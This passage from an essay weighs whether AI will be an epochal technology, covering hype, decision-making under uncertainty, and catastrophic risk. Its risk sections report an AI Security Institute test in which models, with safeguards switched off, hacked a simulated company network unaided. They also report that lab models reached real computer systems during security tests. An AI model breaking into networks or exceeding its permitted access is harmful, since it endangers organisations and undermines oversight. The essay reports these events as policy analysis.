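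Watters concedes that her reading of Narayanan and Kapoor may be ungenerous, and it seems to be, since they say that people and institutions will decide what AI changes. Her claim that AI still doesn't work as advertised is also too sweeping after the advances of 2026. But she is right that AI's rank isn't already fixed. A country that restricts AI in medicine, for example, will get fewer treatments from it, and no one could predict that choice by studying the technology alone.

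### Who gains from calling AI epochal

Many people who call AI epochal also sell it. James O'Sullivan's December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes the fullest case that this should affect how we judge their claims. He describes the prophecy of superintelligence as "a strategy for power". He argues that a company can persuade investors to overlook ordinary business results by claiming to build the last invention humanity will need, and uses this to explain Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, which some estimates then valued at $500 billion.

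O'Sullivan also finds the usual dates suspiciously convenient. Since the mid-twentieth century, forecasters have repeatedly promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, which is soon enough to justify investing now but too far off for anyone to hold them to it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that companies skew debates about how AI affects society by constantly claiming to be on the verge of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across many tasks. Even the field's name began partly as branding. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, recounts that John McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence" for a 1955 funding proposal, largely to distinguish his project from the rival field of cybernetics.

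Having a motive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false. Thomas Edison profited from saying that electric light would replace gas, and it did. But a motive does make the claim weaker evidence. Suppose you give AI a 20% chance of ranking with industry, and a company that sells AI would call it epochal 95% of the time if that was true and 90% of the time if it wasn't. Hearing the company say so should raise your estimate only to about 21%. Suppose a researcher with nothing to sell would say it 60% of the time if it was true and 20% if it wasn't. Hearing it from her should raise your estimate from 20% to about 43%. The right response to a sales pitch is therefore to ignore it, and O'Sullivan's argument gives no reason to believe the opposite of what the pitch claims.

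Many researchers outside AI companies expect AI to be hugely important. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 because of his fears about AI's future, so he had less to gain from promoting Google's products. Jones, who has explained why AI's effects may be slow, still thinks it is likely the most important technology humanity has developed.

However, such agreement is less independent than it looks. Fisher and Severini examine the expert surveys that Bostrom used in 2014 to argue that human-level AI was likely by the middle of the century. One had a response rate of 31%, and about 68% of its respondents came from conferences its organisers had run. Many had probably absorbed the same ideas from Vinge and Kurzweil. O'Sullivan adds that funding from industry and the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as a major risk, influences what academics study. When Karger and colleagues surveyed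 economists, who come from a different tradition, most expected only modest growth.

Doubters have interests too. Critics of AI sell books and lectures, and historians become more important if history is the best guide. The investor Marc Andreessen, an enthusiast, accuses some executives who warn about AI of wanting regulations that would keep out competitors. Since people on every side have interests, motives alone cannot settle the matter.

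Evidence is more reliable when it doesn't depend on who presents it. The proof checker Lean will accept or reject a proof of the Riemann hypothesis whoever paid for it, and the Census Bureau doesn't profit when firms adopt AI. There is now good evidence of this kind about what AI can do, and the evidence about how people use it is improving. There is none yet about AI's eventual rank, so interests can distort the discussion of that question most.

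### Acting before the rank is known

*Prospect*'s *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) describes AI as "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. Governments, schools and companies still have to make decisions about it, but most of these don't require knowing its rank. If preparing for a very large change costs *C* and would save *B* if the change came, it is worth doing whenever the chance of the change is above *C*/*B*. A retraining plan that costs £1 billion and would save £20 billion is worthwhile at any chance above 5%, so people who put the chance at 10% and people who put it at 60% can both support it. Karnofsky's estimate of a 10% chance was enough for Open Philanthropy to make AI a priority.

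The same rule counts against expensive preparations that pay off only if the enthusiasts are right. Edgerton told the Lords committee that hype had led governments to invest far too much in supersonic flight and atomic energy, and to train scientists and engineers for whom there were no jobs, according to Computer Weekly's *Fourth industrial revolution AI scepticism rife at Lords committee*. He thought it would be a disservice to tell parents that their children must learn AI techniques "for a future that might never happen".

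His examples also limit an idea that Fisher and Severini take from Vinge. They suggest that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to build it. Such a belief can get data centres funded, but it can't ensure that the technology becomes widely used. Governments funded supersonic airliners because they believed in them, and most people still cross the Atlantic on subsonic planes.

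Some choices make sense whatever AI's rank. Learning to write clearly and reason about numbers will help a child in most futures, whereas lessons in using this year's chatbot may be useless before she leaves school. A new power line can serve electric cars and heat pumps if the data centres are never built. Choices that are hard to reverse deserve more caution. When waiting does little harm, it is often better to wait, as Vinsel does with new gadgets.

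Waiting is riskier when preparations take longer than the change they are meant for. A person can learn to use a new tool in a week, but a government may need years to redesign its tax system for an economy in which machines earn most of the income. It could take the inexpensive steps now, such as drafting the law and collecting better data, and decide in advance what would trigger the rest, such as a fall in labour's share of national income below a set level. Believers and doubters should agree on the trigger before the figures arrive. Otherwise, believers can dismiss the lack of a fall by saying the effect is late, and doubters can dismiss a fall by saying it is temporary.

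Edgerton warned the committee that once people treat a technique as the force driving society, experts in that technique become the authorities on society too. He wanted Parliament to give the public choices instead of preparing it for a future others had already announced. Fisher and Severini also want more historians, philosophers and political theorists to work on long-range questions, which they blame universities for dismissing and leaving to the technology industry. Computer scientists are the best judges of what a model can do next year, but nurses and teachers are likely to know more about what determines whether their hospital or school should reorganise itself around that model.

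## Whether a lower rank means less danger

If AI turns out to be one more general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer, there is some reason to doubt that it could cause a catastrophe, since a tool with limited abilities can do only limited damage.

But some people who expect modest economic effects still worry about the dangers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. He agrees with them that AI has so far affected jobs and growth as an ordinary technology would, but thinks its risks justify extraordinary government action. Jones, whose argument about weak links is among the best reasons to expect slow growth, wants far more spending on safety.

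### How a minor invention can be a great danger

Nuclear weapons are a minor invention by the removal test, because farms, shops and factories would carry on as before if all of the roughly 12,000 warheads vanished tomorrow. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also place them at the lowest of their three levels of transformation. Yet a large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people. Vaccines, by contrast, have saved hundreds of millions of lives without putting civilisation at risk.

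Danger also depends on how many people can use a technology. In slides for a February 2026 talk, Jones suggests that nuclear weapons are manageable because they are so rare, and invites the audience to imagine that everyone had one. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) points out that AI involves far more people and organisations than nuclear weapons did, many of them private companies. An AI system could therefore do much less damage than a bomb each time someone misuses it and still do more harm in total.

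Knowing that AI would never reach the top rank by any route would rule out the worst disasters. Under Karnofsky's definition, AI can count as transformative by being the main cause of a great transition, for instance as a weapon. A disaster that killed a large part of humanity would qualify, because it would change human life at least as much as farming did. But the doubters' evidence is about growth, adoption and the limits of intelligence, and it doesn't rule out such a disaster. To do that, they would have to examine the dangers themselves, which would make the argument from rank unnecessary.

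### Why harm may come before the benefits

Jones argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks. A factory that automates nineteen of its twenty steps still needs people for the last one, but someone who wants to stop the factory only has to break one step. He suggests that a criminal with an AI that is superhuman at software engineering might hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

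The arithmetic is the same as for the O-rings. Suppose a company has twenty defences, an attacker needs to get past only one, and each holds 99% of the time, independently of the others. All twenty then hold 82% of the time. If AI improves attacks enough that each defence holds only 95% of the time, all twenty hold just 36% of the time. A small gain in the attacker's ability raises the chance of a break-in from 18% to 64%.

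However, attackers have weak links too. Kapoor and Narayanan note that someone planning a biological attack must obtain materials and specialised equipment and have practical know-how. If an attack takes ten steps and the attacker has an even chance at each, it will succeed about once in a thousand tries. If AI made five of those steps certain, the attack would succeed about once in 32. Most attempts would still fail, but the danger would be about thirty times greater long before AI could do the whole job. Jones's argument applies best where AI can carry out an entire attack by itself.

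A British government test suggests that hacking has reached that point. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. A model first beat the institute's earlier network, which was small and weakly defended, in April 2026. The new network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

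*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the test network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all twelve attempts, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all eleven runs that finished, but typically needed $429 and 42.6 hours, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

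The test doesn't show that a criminal could do the same to a real company with the public version. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A good security team might well notice an intruder within fifteen hours. Safeguards will protect less over time, because people can remove them from models that anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimates how far such models trail the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a downloadable model could match GPT-6.2 Astra by about mid-2027.

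The expected wave of cyberattacks hasn't come so far. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. That was still true in November, when the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The doubters can fairly say that AI's abilities have again grown faster than its effects. But the harms may be delayed much less than the benefits, since a criminal doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator.

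### Resilience against restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that normal technology is safe. Their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute calls for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Their proposals against hacking include paying people who report flaws and using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. Those against biological attacks include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI.

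The alternative is to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan think this would work badly for AI:

1. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months.
2. Restrictions would therefore have to keep growing, from the newest models to downloadable ones, and perhaps to what researchers may publish.
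3. They would take useful tools away from everybody in order to stop a few criminals.
4. Society would depend on a single barrier, which could fail if someone found a much cheaper way to train models.

In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology. The main problems would then be familiar ones such as inequality, and confining powerful AI to a few companies and government offices would add to them. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that they oppose only what they see as overly aggressive safety laws, such as the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, and not laws against harms that AI already causes.

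Some history also supports them. The American government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, and because they were free to all, defenders used them to fix their own systems. But a model that can complete a whole break-in goes further than tools that only find flaws, so the precedent is less reassuring than it was.

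The main reply is that resilience also takes time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", but defenders usually do. Hospitals and small government offices are the kind of organisation that the doubters expect to take decades to reorganise around AI. If the doubters are right, they should also expect these places to be slow to defend themselves.

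AI can speed up defence, but less easily than attack. Martin summarises an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official. An attacker's program gets an immediate signal of whether a break-in worked, and can try again if it failed. Defenders have no such clear signal, and they have to change systems that people are using. A bad fix can shut down a company as thoroughly as an attack, so somebody has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it. Chismon says automated defence can't yet be relied on. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC nevertheless expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

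*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures, the forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users of AI, whereas the most aggressive ones will determine how fast it spreads. That is debatable for the economy as a whole but clearly right about crime. Resilience also depends on learning from small failures before large ones happen. The institute's tests went from a weak network to a hardened one in eight months, and in that time a school that sets its computer budget once a year might have had one chance to respond.

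Restriction and resilience are more compatible than this dispute suggests. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines adaptation as reducing AI's expected harms without changing which abilities developers create or how those abilities spread, and recommends combining it with measures that do change these things. Even Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time. A six-month delay could help a hospital with a list of known security flaws a great deal, but it would help little if nobody used the time to fix them. For hacking, a short delay combined with a lot of repair work seems better than either alone.

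Governments may not do the repairs. In his slides on the original essay, Narayanan sums up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." He and Kapoor are gloomier in their reply to Thompson, where they call governments' record on resilience underwhelming and blame the American government's difficulty in passing laws and getting agencies to cooperate. Their preferred policy therefore depends on governments improving that record.

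Their case against drastic measures has another weakness. They describe their predictions as the median outcome and deliberately attach no probabilities to them. The median house never burns down, but its owner is still wise to insure it. Likewise, whether a restriction is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely the abnormal outcomes are, which a median leaves out.

### Which dangers depend on AI's rank

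Researchers increasingly assess the dangers of AI separately. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated risks that included dangerous AI abilities, reckless competition between developers and the concentration of power. These risks depend on different things about AI, and slow adoption protects against some much better than others.

| Danger | What it requires | Whether slow adoption helps |
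|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI far more capable than people | Only partly, since such AI could first appear inside a laboratory |
| Misuse | Great skill at one harmful task | Very little, since attackers can adopt AI quickly |
| Accidents | AI in charge of something important | Yes, because fewer systems depend on it |
| Concentrated power | AI that replaces many officials, soldiers or workers | Partly, but a ruler or company may adopt it before everyone else |

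Loss of control is the danger most closely tied to AI being radically transformative. Jones compares it to learning that an alien spaceship near Pluto is on its way to Earth, and quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's question about how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. The question doesn't arise if AI never becomes much more capable than people. But that doesn't reassure doubters who expect very capable AI to spread slowly, because an intelligence explosion could produce a dangerous system while most businesses were still deciding how to use the previous one.

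People can misuse AI even if it isn't a new kind of mind and they have no new motives. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers AI unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase the speed and scale of their attacks.

Ordinary AI can cause accidents. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a faulty system at a wastewater plant, which could release untreated sewage and harm people and sea life far away. Faults may also appear in many places at once if companies build their products on the same model. Milder accidents have already happened. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, mostly by simple means.

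*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that power can become concentrated without an AI system behaving badly. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people to watch a population of 16 million. Software that could read every message and flag the suspicious ones would let a government do much of that work with a small staff. Such a government could last for generations even if AI did not raise economic growth.

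Jones has estimated how much safety is worth. He values preventing one death at $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of national income every year. The calculation assumes the money would remove the whole risk, which Jones admits is a simplification.

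His actual suggestion is far smaller, about $100 billion a year, which is a third of 1% of American output, or about $300 per American. He argues that AI companies will spend too little on their own because they don't bear the risks they create for everyone else, and he raises the idea of taxing AI chips to pay for safety work. By his method, the spending would be worthwhile if it cut a 1% risk by 6%, or a 0.1% risk by 60%. AI's effect on growth isn't part of the calculation. A doubter who thinks the money would be wasted has to argue that the risk is tiny or that spending would barely reduce it.
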